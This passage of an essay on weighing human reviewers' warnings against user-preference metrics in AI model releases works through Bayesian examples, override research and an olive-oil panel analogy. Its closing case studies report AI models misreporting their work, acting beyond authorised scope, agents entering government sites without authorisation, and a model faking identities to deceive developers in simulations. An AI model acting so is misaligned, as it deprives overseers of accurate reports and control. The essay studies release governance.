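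Human reviewers could also predict particular behaviours. Twenty specific predictions per release would fill a log much faster than one overall warning, but they wouldn't be 20 independent tests, since a model that flatters more may also be more likely to give in under pressure. To show whether reviewers are good at foreseeing harm, the predictions would also have to cover effects on users.

### When a veto hides the outcome

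In the hypothetical log, the company released every model its reviewers flagged, which is unrealistic. If a company vetoes a model, it never learns what would have happened to users, so it can't check whether the warning that led to the veto was accurate.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a lender, who finds out whether an applicant would repay a loan only by making it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem with bail, where past decisions hide some of the outcomes that risk scores are supposed to predict, because someone in jail cannot miss a court date. D'Amour (2025) makes the general point in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data come from the decision system people are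 trying to improve.

The distortion can be severe. The table shows how the same reviewers' record would look if the company had vetoed some of the 20 candidates they flagged.

| What the company did | Bad releases flagged | Good releases flagged | Apparent likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released all 20 | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 6.0 |
| Vetoed 10 at random (6 bad, 4 good) | 6 of 14 | 4 of 76 | 8.1 |
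| Vetoed the 10 most worrying (9 bad, 1 good) | 3 of 11 | 7 of 79 | 3.1 |
| Vetoed all 20 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 72 | Cannot be calculated |

If a company always obeyed its reviewers, its log would contain no confirmed case of them catching a bad release, because no release they objected to would have reached users. If it obeyed only their most convincing warnings, it could compare only the weaker ones with what happened to users, and the reviewers would look half as informative as they were. An executive could then use that record to argue for ignoring them.

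In lending, the distortion usually makes the method under test look better than it is. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that lenders approve the applicants who look least risky, so a credit-scoring model appears more accurate on people who received loans than it would be on all applicants.

Whether a company can correct the distortion depends on how it chose what to veto. If it vetoed half of the flagged candidates at random, it can count each of the other half twice, which turns 6 of 14 back into 12 of 20. But if a manager vetoed candidates because of an unrecorded conversation, the company can't work out the right weights from the log. Kozodoi and colleagues describe the same problem when bank staff overrule a credit score for reasons that aren't in the data.

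### Recovering some of the missing evidence

The company can at least calculate the range of possible likelihood ratios. In the case where it vetoed the ten most worrying candidates, if all ten would have been bad, the hit rate would be 13/21, the false-alarm rate 7/79 and the likelihood ratio 7.0. If all ten would have been good, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.4. Without further evidence, the company should report that whole range rather than the apparent 3.1 from the log.

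To narrow the range, an AI company could give a random share of its vetoed candidates to a few hundred informed volunteers. There is a precedent in lending. Kozodoi and colleagues had data from a lender that had approved some loans at random, which let them see how applicants behaved when no model had selected them. However, the lender bore most of the cost of its bad loans, while the volunteers would bear the harm from a bad chatbot. Such a trial is reasonable if the reviewers think the model is long-winded, but not if they think it will encourage delusions. A small trial would also miss rare harms. For the more dangerous candidates, the company can replay old conversations instead, though that measures only the model's behaviour.

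It can also test reviewers on a mix of old models, some with known faults and some that caused no trouble. HH would be an obvious choice for OpenAI, but its staff might recognise it, so the test would work better with new reviewers. Williams and colleagues tried a similar test on their automated audit and found that it would have detected the calculator trick in GPT-5.1 before release. They treat this as limited evidence because it involved one fairly common behaviour. Tests on old models also cover only the faults that someone eventually discovered.

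Two other remedies come from research on missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies patients whose potential for recovery could not be observed because of earlier treatment decisions. It uses experts' guesses about what would have happened, and evaluates these uncertain cases separately from those with known outcomes. For a vetoed model, this would mean judging the reviewers by the opinions of other experts, who might share their blind spots. The paper also describes a strategy that uses differences between decision-makers. If a lenient manager releases models that a strict one would have vetoed, those releases show what happens when such models reach users. Few AI companies have enough release managers for this, and companies are unlikely to assign candidate models to managers at random.

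Planting faults is probably the most practical way to get more data. The company makes versions of a model with a deliberate defect, such as giving in whenever a user objects, and mixes them with sound versions in the reviewers' ordinary work. It can make as many faulty versions as it needs, and it doesn't have to release any of them because it already knows which ones are faulty. If reviewers catch around 60% of faulty versions, estimating that rate to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 92 of them, since 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1² is about 92.

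The hit rate for planted faults will probably overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. The company can plant only faults that it has thought of, and it may make them more obvious than real faults. Reviewers who know that half of the versions are faulty will also search harder than they would during a normal release, and perhaps raise more false alarms. The company should therefore plant faults rarely and without notice, and log the results separately from those of real releases. The test measures only whether reviewers can find a defect, so the company still needs the studies of errors, dependence and regret to learn whether the defect harms anyone.

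## Deciding when reviewers and metrics conflict

Reviewers' track record shows how seriously to take their warnings in general. To decide whether to release a particular model, a company also has to judge how much its users' approval should reassure it and how much worse a bad launch would be than a delay.

### A decision procedure

The company should first separate the claims in a reviewer's objection. The reviewer may be claiming that users will dislike the model, that it has a certain property, or that the property breaks a rule or harms people. The company can drop any prediction about users' tastes that the A/B test has contradicted and still pursue the other claims.

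The next question is whether the metrics could have detected the problem. One way to check is to write down, before anyone sees the results, what the win rate would probably be if the reviewer were right. If the complaint is that the answers are far too long, the candidate ought to lose, so a win is good evidence against the complaint. If the complaint is flattery, the candidate might well win because of it, so a win is weak evidence against the complaint. A win is also weak evidence against a complaint about harm that is too rare or too slow for the test to detect.

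Even when a test measures the right thing, a statistically significant win can be a false positive. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) shows how to calculate the chance of this. Suppose a company tests 1,000 product changes, of which 100 are real improvements. With the usual 80% power, it detects 80 of those. The other 900 changes have no effect, but 2.5% of them, or about 22, show a significant improvement by chance. About 22% of the apparent wins are therefore false. A company with millions of ratings can reduce that figure by requiring stronger evidence before declaring a win.

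Unusually large gains in a metric deserve extra suspicion. In *The Imperfections of A/B Testing*, Kohavi (2024) recalls that when a change at Microsoft seemed to improve the main metric by more than 5%, his team searched hard for a mistake and found one 90% of the time. If a chatbot suddenly becomes much more popular, the cause may be a mistake in the model that users like.

The company then needs to know how often the reviewers catch real faults and how often they raise false alarms. It can estimate both rates from its log of past warnings or by planting faults for reviewers to find. The rates should be for the same kind of objection as the current one, since a good record of spotting flattery is only weak evidence that reviewers can spot bad medical advice.

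The developer also has to estimate how bad the harm would be, how many people it would reach, and whether anyone could undo it. OpenAI needed about a day to move everyone off HH, but a rollback can't restore the savings of a user who has already spent them. Delay can also harm users. If the candidate gives better answers about medicines, holding it back leaves users with worse ones.

The company can then choose between four options:

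| Decision | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Launch | The chance of a bad release is so low that a delay would cost more than it saved |
| Limited trial | The harm would be mild and reversible, and the trial can measure what the reviewers object to |
| Hold | The concern is serious and plausible, and a test could probably settle it within days |
| Rejection | A test has confirmed a serious fault, or the fault is obvious from the conversations |

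A limited trial is worth running only if it measures something new. Another two weeks of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would mostly repeat the evidence the company already has. Rejecting a candidate model rules out only that version, so the team can fix the fault and try again.

### A worked example

A hypothetical company finds that 5% of its candidate models at this stage are bad, meaning it wouldn't release them if it knew all their effects. Its reviewers flag 60% of bad candidates and 10% of good ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 6. They have just flagged one candidate for flattering users, and users prefer it to the current model.

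Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, is easiest to use with odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 6 gives odds of 6 to 19, which is a probability of 6 ÷ (6 + 19), or 24%. Given the warning, a bad release is almost five times as likely as before, but the candidate is still probably fine.

Since people tend to like flattery, suppose that 80% of bad releases win their A/B tests, compared with 70% of good ones. A win is then 80/70, or about 1.14, times as likely for a bad release as for a good one. The odds that the release is bad rise to about 6.9 to 19, which is a probability of about 27%. In this example, the users' approval should make the company slightly more worried.

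If a bad launch does ten times as much harm as a delay, and a delay would prevent it, the company should hold the release whenever the chance of a bad launch is above 10%. At 27%, the expected harm from launching is equal to that of 2.7 delays, so the company should hold the release.

Now suppose the reviewers are much less accurate, flagging 30% of bad releases and 25% of good ones. Their likelihood ratio is only 1.2. After the same warning and A/B result, the chance of a bad release is about 7%, so the company should launch.

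The type of complaint can also reverse the decision. Suppose the strong reviewers had complained about wordiness, and only 20% of releases with that flaw would win an A/B test. With the other numbers unchanged, the win would reduce the chance that the release is bad from 24% to 8%, and the company should launch.

The table shows how the decision about flattery changes with the cost of a bad launch. In every case, users preferred the candidate.

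| Cost of a bad launch | Hold above | Strong reviewers object (27%) | Weak reviewers object (7%) | Strong reviewers don't object (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 delays | 33% | Launch | Launch | Launch |
| 10 delays | 10% | Hold | Launch | Launch |
| 20 delays | 5% | Hold | Hold | Launch |
| 50 delays | 2% | Hold | Hold | Hold |

In the bottom row, the company would hold back a popular model that nobody had complained about. If it thinks a bad launch would do that much harm, it needs better tests than an A/B test and a reviewer panel.

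The cut-offs assume that a delay always prevents the harm. If the company would find the fault only half the time, the 10% cut-off becomes 20%. That is below 27%, so the company should still hold the release.

No company will know its numbers this precisely, but the decision may not depend on the exact values. Based on the earlier log of 100 releases, the likelihood ratio could be between 2.8 and 12.7. In this example, that range puts the chance that the candidate is bad between 14% and 43%, which is always above the 10% threshold. The starting chance that a candidate is bad can matter more. If only 1% of candidates were bad, the final chance would be about 6% and the company should launch. If 20% were bad, as in that log, the final chance would be 63%.

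A company with almost no record of its reviewers' accuracy can calculate how accurate they would need to be to justify holding the release. Given these costs and this A/B result, it should hold the release if its reviewers are at least 1.85 times as likely to object to a bad release as to a good one. Managers might be confident that this likelihood ratio is above 2 even if they couldn't defend an estimate of 6.

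#### When the evidence overlaps

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the warning and the A/B result are independent once we know whether the release is good or bad. For example, bad releases that reviewers flag must win their A/B tests as often as bad releases that reviewers miss. That could easily be false. If reviewers tend to flag warm models, and warm models nearly always win whether or not they do harm, the win adds no information beyond the warning and the chance stays at 24%. Ideally the company would use the A/B results of past releases that reviewers flagged, but it may have only a handful.

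Assuming independence can cause a larger error when several reviewers object. Three independent objections, each with a likelihood ratio of 6, would raise the chance from 5% to 92%. But if the three reviewers all learned the same habits, or discussed the model with each other, their objections may provide little more evidence than a single objection.

In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), fifteen people who run A/B tests for a living each guessed the winners of 50 real web page tests. They agreed so often that their 15 opinions had the statistical weight of about 1.8 independent ones. A company should therefore treat the panel's verdict as a single piece of evidence and use the panel's own hit rate, instead of multiplying the reviewers' ratios together.

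### The case against vetoes

A large body of research suggests that people who overrule statistics usually make things worse. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the predictions of professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas used only some of the information the professionals had, yet they were more accurate in almost every case, according to Kahneman and Klein in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman, a well-known sceptic about expert intuition, wrote the article with Klein, who defended it.

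Later reviews reached similar conclusions. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average than professionals in studies of health and behaviour. The formulas did better in 63 of the 136 studies and the professionals in only 8, with no real difference in the other 65. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covers 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners and reports a smaller advantage for statistical methods.

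Much of the advantage of formulas over expert judgement comes from consistency. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 experiment in which Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because a formula applies the same weights every time.

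Studies of overrides are more relevant to a reviewer veto. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large American city who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant. The selective labels problem also arises here, but the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could use the more lenient judges' cases to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released.

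With the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants as each judge, the judges' overrides raised misconduct before trial, such as missed court dates and new arrests, by 2.4 percentage points. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent made overrides no better than random.

The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. Model reviewers might react similarly to a scandal like HH and spend months flagging responses just for being friendly.

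Studies of other workplaces have found similar results. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found that managers at 15 firms who overrode a job test's recommendations when hiring ended up with worse employees on average. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) describes a field experiment in which merchants at a car parts retailer did harm on average by overriding demand forecasts, though it also cites research suggesting that store managers' discretion can raise profits. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes from earlier experiments that people typically misjudge when to depart from an algorithm's advice.

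#### Experts' record with A/B tests

Software companies have their own reasons to distrust experts. At companies with published figures, Kohavi reports that about 8% to 33% of experiments succeed, with a median of 10%, even though staff had judged practically all of the ideas tested worth building. At Microsoft, according to Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016), a third of ideas helped, a third made no significant difference and a third did harm.

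Experts overlook good ideas as well. Kohavi and Thomke (2017), in *Getting the Most Out of A/B and Other Controlled Tests*, describe a Microsoft employee who suggested a new way to display advertising headlines on the search engine Bing. Managers gave the idea a low priority. When someone finally tested it, it raised revenue by 12%, and Kohavi calls the test the most successful experiment in Bing's history.

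The practitioners in Dooskin's study picked the right web page 48.5% of the time, while guessing at random would have given 50%. A majority vote got 24 of the 50 tests right, and their most confident guesses were no better. Dooskin's company sells an AI product that predicts such results, so it benefits if human experts look bad. With only 50 tests, the result is also consistent with a true accuracy from about 38% to 58%.

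GoodUI's *Beyond Opinions About Opinions* is more encouraging. Visitors to a website about A/B tests made 70,149 guesses about test results and got about 59% right. In a class that Kohavi taught, students choosing among three possible results were right 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. GoodUI has the opposite commercial interest, since it sells data meant to help people predict such tests. Some of the experiments may also have been well known.

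GoodUI also points out that success rates don't measure how well people predict. Someone who expected nine out of ten ideas to fail would usually be right at a company where nine out of ten did. Still, the evidence suggests that experts are at best modestly better than chance at guessing what users will choose.

### When experts should overrule the numbers

The A/B evidence, in which designers failed to guess which web page would sell more, counts only against reviewers' predictions that users will dislike a model. The company should side with the users on that question anyway. Recognising flattery in a conversation is a different skill, so the evidence doesn't count against reviewers who object to a model because it flatters users.

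Kohavi compares A/B tests with drug trials. Under American rules in 1938, doctors judged which drugs were right for their patients, but by 1970 regulators had decided that doctors couldn't tell effective drugs from useless ones. This is a good argument for controlled experiments. But drug trials test whether patients get better, while a chatbot's win rate is more like a survey of which pill patients prefer. By Kohavi's reasoning, a company worried about harm should run an experiment that measures harm.

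The research that Meehl began has a similar limit. Its formulas and the professionals tried to predict the same outcome, and researchers could check both against what happened, but a win rate isn't a prediction of harm. Kahneman and Klein list what a useful formula needs, including the right variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, many similar cases, and conditions that won't change soon. An AI company with five major updates a year, each trained differently from the last, will struggle to meet those requirements.

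Meehl also allowed for an exception that psychologists call the broken leg. Suppose a formula that is usually right predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday. If the professor breaks a leg on Thursday, anyone who knows should overrule the formula, because the injury is decisive and the formula doesn't include it. A reviewer who finds a candidate model telling users to stop taking their medication has a similar reason to overrule user preference.

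People can sometimes tell when a score is wrong. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child maltreatment hotline where a glitch made a risk tool show staff some incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, so they must have been using other information about the family.

Nearly everyone who overrules a formula thinks they know a decisive fact it missed, as the hiring managers presumably did. A company can ask a reviewer to name that fact, show it to a colleague, and explain why the metrics wouldn't already reflect it.

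The 10% of bail judges who outperformed the algorithm seem to have used information it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The better judges were no more experienced than the others, so a court could not have identified them by seniority.

Research on sales forecasts gives another reason to take objections seriously. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* describes how managers at four British supply-chain companies adjusted statistical forecasts. Large adjustments were more likely to be worth making, because managers are reluctant to make one without a very good reason. Downward adjustments helped more often than upward ones, and Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, attribute the difference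 to optimism. Objecting to a popular model is loosely comparable to making a large downward adjustment, which suggests that a company should be more suspicious of last-minute reasons to launch than of last-minute reasons to wait.

#### When to trust a feeling

Sometimes a reviewer can't name a decisive fact and has only intuition to go on. Kahneman and Klein argue that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, and that people develop it only if their work provides reliable cues and enough practice to learn them, with quick and clear feedback. Firefighters can learn to sense that a building is about to collapse, but stock pickers can't do the same for rising shares because the cues don't exist. People who lack the skill can feel just as sure as people who have it, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is reliable.

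A person can also have good intuitions about one part of a job and bad ones about another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and give the example of auditors who are good at checking accounts receivable but may be much worse at spotting fraud. A reviewer who has rated thousands of conversations for practice, and learned each time whether the rating was right, may well be able to sense reliably when a new model is more flattering. No reviewer gets quick, clear feedback on whether a model makes people dependent over several months, so reviewers' intuitions about dependence deserve much less weight.

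People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions came true. An AI company could make a milder version of this mistake by investigating the models its reviewers flag much more thoroughly than others. It would find something wrong with most of them, as it would with any model it examined that closely, and the reviewers would come to believe their hunches were nearly always right.

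### Turning "it feels off" into a test

Kahneman and Klein think real experts are good at noticing when a case doesn't fit any familiar pattern. If someone who knows a chatbot's earlier versions well says the new one feels off, the company has good reason to investigate, but not yet to reject the model.

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit provide a useful precedent. They could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and drew up a list of the signs they had been using. Some of the signs weren't yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. In a later study, researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and used the results to create a training programme.

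An AI company can investigate its reviewers' unease in a similar way, though it will usually have only a few days. If three testers say a candidate model feels off, the panel leader can go through the saved conversations with each tester separately, asking where the model first felt off and what an earlier version would have written instead.

If the testers have few examples, the team can try Klein's premortem. Everyone imagines that the launch has been a disaster and spends two minutes writing down why. People often stop voicing doubts once an organisation has committed to a plan, and this exercise makes finding problems part of the task.

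By Tuesday the leader has 11 conversations, 7 of them about quarrels. The candidate model seems to side with whoever is talking to it. "Too eager to please" would be hard to test, so the leader chooses a narrower description: the model tells both people in a quarrel that they are right.

The team then writes matched pairs of prompts that differ only in what it wants to test. It invents 100 disputes and describes each one twice, once as told by each party, with the same facts. In a dispute between a landlord and a tenant, for example, a model that goes by the facts shouldn't side with the landlord in one prompt and the tenant in the other. The candidate and the current model each answer all 200 prompts.

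Before anyone reads the answers, the company sets a threshold and a deadline. It will reject the candidate if the share of quarrels in which the model backs both sides has risen by more than five percentage points, with the whole 95% confidence interval above five. It will decide on Thursday evening. It also agrees on what to do if the result is unclear, such as extending the hold once, for two days. Otherwise, people will interpret an unclear result as a pass or a failure depending on whether they want to launch.

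Reviewers who haven't heard the complaint read the 400 answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote them, and mark whose side each answer takes. If the current model backs both sides in 12 of the 100 quarrels and the candidate does so in 31, the rise is 19 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 30. The company then rejects the candidate, and the team that built it knows to fix its tendency to back both sides.

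A test is worth the delay only if its result could change the decision. In the worked example, the chance that the release was bad was 27% when the company began its hold. Suppose its test would fail 80% of the bad releases that reach it and 10% of the good ones. If the candidate fails, the chance rises to 74%. If it passes, the chance falls to 7%, which is below the 10% cut-off, so the company can launch. But if the test caught only half of the bad releases, a pass would still leave a 17% chance, and the company could not launch even after the delay.

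Passing the test also clears the model of only the fault that the leader described. If the testers are still uneasy about other conversations, a second test may be reasonable. But the company should limit the number of tests, because each one is another chance for a good model to fail by bad luck.

### Fixed vetoes and weighted scores

A company can build reviewers' concerns into its rules in two ways. With a fixed veto, certain findings stop the release regardless of the other scores. With a weighted score, the company adds up all the evidence and stops the release if the total passes a limit.

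Taking logarithms turns the multiplications in the worked example into additions, so the calculation is a kind of weighted score. A warning from the strong reviewers adds 1.79 to the total, and a win in the A/B test adds 0.13. Both count against the model, but the warning counts about 13 times as much. A manager who discussed the same evidence in a meeting would probably have given the win far more weight and counted it in the model's favour.

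Meehl's research supports using a score. People are often good at gathering information but bad at combining it, so reviewers can supply the ratings and a formula can weigh them. The research also applies to launch meetings. Managers who look at a dashboard, listen to the testers and talk until they reach a decision are combining evidence informally, and formulas often outperform that method.

A combined score lets success on one measure make up for failure on another. Suppose a company gives popularity and honesty equal weight. A model that scores 90 for popularity and 30 for honesty averages 60, the same as a model that scores 60 on both. A team could then get a dishonest model released by making it more charming, unless dishonesty were grounds for a veto.

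A veto is also the right rule for very severe harms. As the harm from a bad launch rises from ten times that of a delay to a thousand times, the probability of a bad launch needed to justify delaying the release falls from 10% to 0.1%, so almost any credible warning is enough.

But vetoes can do more harm than good if reviewers are unreliable. Suppose the hypothetical company assesses 1,000 candidates, of which 50 are bad, and delays every one that its reviewers flag. The strong reviewers would stop 30 bad releases and 95 good ones. If a bad launch does as much harm as ten delays, those 125 delays would prevent harm equal to 300 delays. The weak reviewers would stop 15 bad releases and about 238 good ones, causing about 253 delays to prevent harm equal to 150, so the company would be better off ignoring them.

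Adding more vetoes makes this worse. If ten independent checks each wrongly stop 5% of good releases, together they will stop 40% of them.

Most companies would probably do best to combine vetoes with a score. They could keep vetoes for a short list of serious faults that they have defined in writing and can confirm with a test, such as encouraging a user's delusions. Every other concern, including unease that nobody can yet explain, would go into the score. A high enough total would trigger a hold, which could delay the launch by a few days, but only a confirmed fault could stop it. The company has to set the weights and the limit before it sees a candidate's results, because a manager who can adjust them afterwards can get almost any model through.

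## Who holds the veto and how it has been used

Setting the weights and limits in advance does little good if the person who wants to launch can change them later, so someone else needs the power to enforce them. Olive oil producers in Europe have worked under a similar arrangement since the early 1990s, and its details are a useful guide to designing a reviewer's veto.

### The olive oil test

A producer can't sell an oil as extra virgin in the European Union if an official tasting panel finds a defect in it, even if the oil passes the required chemical tests. This holds no matter how many people enjoy the defect, as many of the Californians who tasted rancid oil did.

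The panel's procedure comes from an intergovernmental body, the International Olive Council, and its *Method for the Organoleptic Assessment of Virgin Olive Oil* (2024). The EU's olive oil regulation includes an earlier version as an annex, *International Olive Council’s Method for the Organoleptic Assessment of Virgin Olive Oil* (2020).

Each test needs 8 to 12 tasters, selected, trained and monitored by a panel leader. They work in silence from coded glasses and should taste no more than four oils in a session. Each taster marks on a ten-centimetre scale how strongly they perceive each defect, such as a rancid, musty or winey flavour, and each positive attribute. Bitterness counts as positive, even though most of the Californians disliked it.

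The panel leader then calculates the median rating for each defect and uses the highest of those medians to grade the oil. An extra virgin oil must have a defect median of 0.0 and a fruitiness median above 0.0. If the defect median is above 0.0 but no higher than 3.5, and the oil is still fruity, the veto denies it the extra virgin grade, but the producer can still sell it as virgin olive oil.

Suppose eight tasters rate an oil's rancidity at 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 and 3.0. The median is halfway between the fourth and fifth ratings, which is 0.6, so the oil is graded virgin rather than extra virgin. If the fifth taster had found no rancidity, the median would be 0.0 and the oil would be free of defects for grading purposes, even if the other three had each rated it 9. Neither one very sensitive taster nor three out of eight can therefore keep an oil out of the extra virgin grade.

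An oil can pass under this rule even when most tasters find a defect, if they use different words for it. If three of the eight call an oil rancid, another three call it musty and two find nothing wrong, both medians are 0.0 and the oil passes. An AI company that copied the rule would have the same problem if six of eight reviewers thought a model was at fault but described the fault differently. It would need to agree on terms first, or have a separate rule for general unease.

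The method also includes a check on how much the tasters differ. The leader calculates a robust coefficient of variation, which measures the spread of the ratings relative to their median, for fruitiness and for the defect that decides the grade. If it is above 20%, the panel has to taste the oil again in another session. If that happens often, the International Olive Council recommends more training. The coefficient can't be calculated for a defect whose median is zero, because that would require dividing by zero, so three strong objections out of eight would not trigger a repeat through this check.

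The leader of a tasting panel has to hide their own opinion and stop forceful tasters from imposing theirs. But a leader who sees an anomaly on a taster's sheet can invite that taster to revise it. This is sensible if the taster marked the wrong line, but risky if the taster is the only one who noticed something. A company that lets its model reviewers revise their ratings should at least keep the original ones.

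Government representatives on the International Olive Council, not the tasters, decide with advice which flavours count as defects and where the limits lie. The council adopted the current version of the rules in November 2023, citing the unanimous position of its tasting experts. A panel can't change an oil's grade because it dislikes the oil for some other reason.

#### Producers' objections

Bottlers, particularly in Spain, have long complained that the test is subjective and leaves them legally exposed, since one panel may pass an oil that another fails. They also point out that an oil that was faultless when it left the factory may taste rancid after months under a shop's lights, and that the producer gets the blame.

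The complaint about inconsistent panels is partly right, but the problem is mostly with borderline oils. Suppose half of all trained tasters would notice an oil's faint defect. If their judgements are independent, a panel of eight will fail the oil about 64% of the time, and two such panels will disagree about 46% of the time. If nine tasters in ten would notice the defect, practically every panel will fail the oil, and if only one in ten would, about one panel in 200 will.

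The council says it allowed for the method's error when it set the limits, so it treats them as absolute. That makes the rule easy to apply, but an appeal does more to protect a producer whose oil has a median of 0.1. Under Regulation 2568/91, which governed official checks in the EU until 2022, a producer whose oil failed could ask for two counter-assessments by other approved panels, at least one of them from the country that produced the oil. The oil kept its declared grade if both panels confirmed it. Otherwise, the producer paid for the extra tastings.

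Laboratories can measure oxidation, but no set of instruments yet covers every flavour defect that a panel can detect. Producers would still like laboratory tests to replace the panel, because a machine gives the same reading twice. Oil that has deteriorated with age since leaving the factory shouldn't be called extra virgin, because the buyer pays for what is in the bottle. Producers do have a fair grievance about who should bear the cost of bad storage.

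AI companies can't copy all of the olive oil system, which has a settled list of defects and panels with decades of practice identifying them. Olive oil's lower grade is also hard to reproduce for AI models. A company could offer a disputed model as an optional preview with a warning, but in an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a warning did little to reduce a sycophantic chatbot's influence.

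### GPT-6.1 Astra

In the best-known case of an AI company stopping its own release, OpenAI said on 28 September 2026 that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. In the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) calls the decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons.

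The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had become less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and worse at staying within what they had allowed, which OpenAI calls scope authorization. The model would go ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

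The improvement and the second fault are closely related. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), Jain said the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Users who want a task finished may well prefer a model that doesn't keep stopping to ask, and they can't mark a model down for an action it concealed. Preference data would therefore have been poor evidence against either complaint, much as a win rate is poor evidence against a complaint about flattery.

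OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a win rate, A/B result or user ratings for GPT-6.1 Astra, and the press reports give none, so nobody outside the company can say whether users would have preferred it. OpenAI gave up a more capable model, but it may not have overruled user preference.

The case also does not show how much weight OpenAI gives to reviewers' judgement alone. Researchers raised concerns during internal testing, but the model also scored poorly on alignment tests, which measure how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. With HH in April 2025, the testers had only a feeling and no sycophancy test to back it up. This time the company had specific faults, test results and a comparison with an earlier model. It kept the promise it made after HH to treat bad behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, but this was much easier than blocking one because of a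 vague warning when the A/B test looked good.

The timing made the decision even easier. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after its agents were involved in an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it restarted a large training run on 28 August. A week before the GPT-6.1 decision, it again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. Launching a model that was worse at staying within its instructions would have been very hard to defend that week. But the company gave up the launch just before its annual developer conference, where it could have announced the model, as Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

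#### How high the bar was

"Worse than its predecessor" is a relative standard, and OpenAI released the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, even though it had problems too. OpenAI had described it as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that in simulations it carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, for example by creating fake identities to deceive developers. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Transformer, a publication about AI, also reported that GPT-6 Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models.

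The veto also covered only one model. OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom page lists a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra from 26 October and links to the launch of GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the next Astra model seven weeks after the cancellation. Its main findings, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), were that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

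That is also a decline in honesty about what the model did, but it didn't stop the release. The decline may have been much smaller than GPT-6.1 Astra's, or OpenAI may have objected mainly to the combination of concealment and unauthorised action. Without comparable scores for the cancelled model, outsiders can't tell whether the company applied the same limit both times. Olive oil producers, by contrast, can look up the number that separates extra virgin from virgin.

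OpenAI has used a different kind of limit for dangerous abilities. In August 2026 it expanded its testing of GPT-6 Astra and paused some internal work because it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This kind of threshold depends on what a model can do, so it can apply to a model that behaves perfectly and that every reviewer likes.

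### The erotic chatbot

In March 2026 OpenAI indefinitely shelved its plan for an erotic mode in ChatGPT. The company's advisory council had warned that users could become emotionally attached to the chatbot, and reports of people harmed by such attachments had made the warning harder to dismiss. The experts appear to have stopped a product that many users wanted.

The advisers probably had some influence. OpenAI said it would do long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding whether to release the mode, and these topics are close to the advisers' concerns. But it had other reasons to stop. Its age checks weren't accurate enough to keep children out reliably, and it hadn't solved the technical problem of producing explicit content safely. It was also moving away from risky consumer projects. Any of these could have been enough, and the public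 evidence doesn't show that OpenAI would have launched the mode if the advisers had approved.

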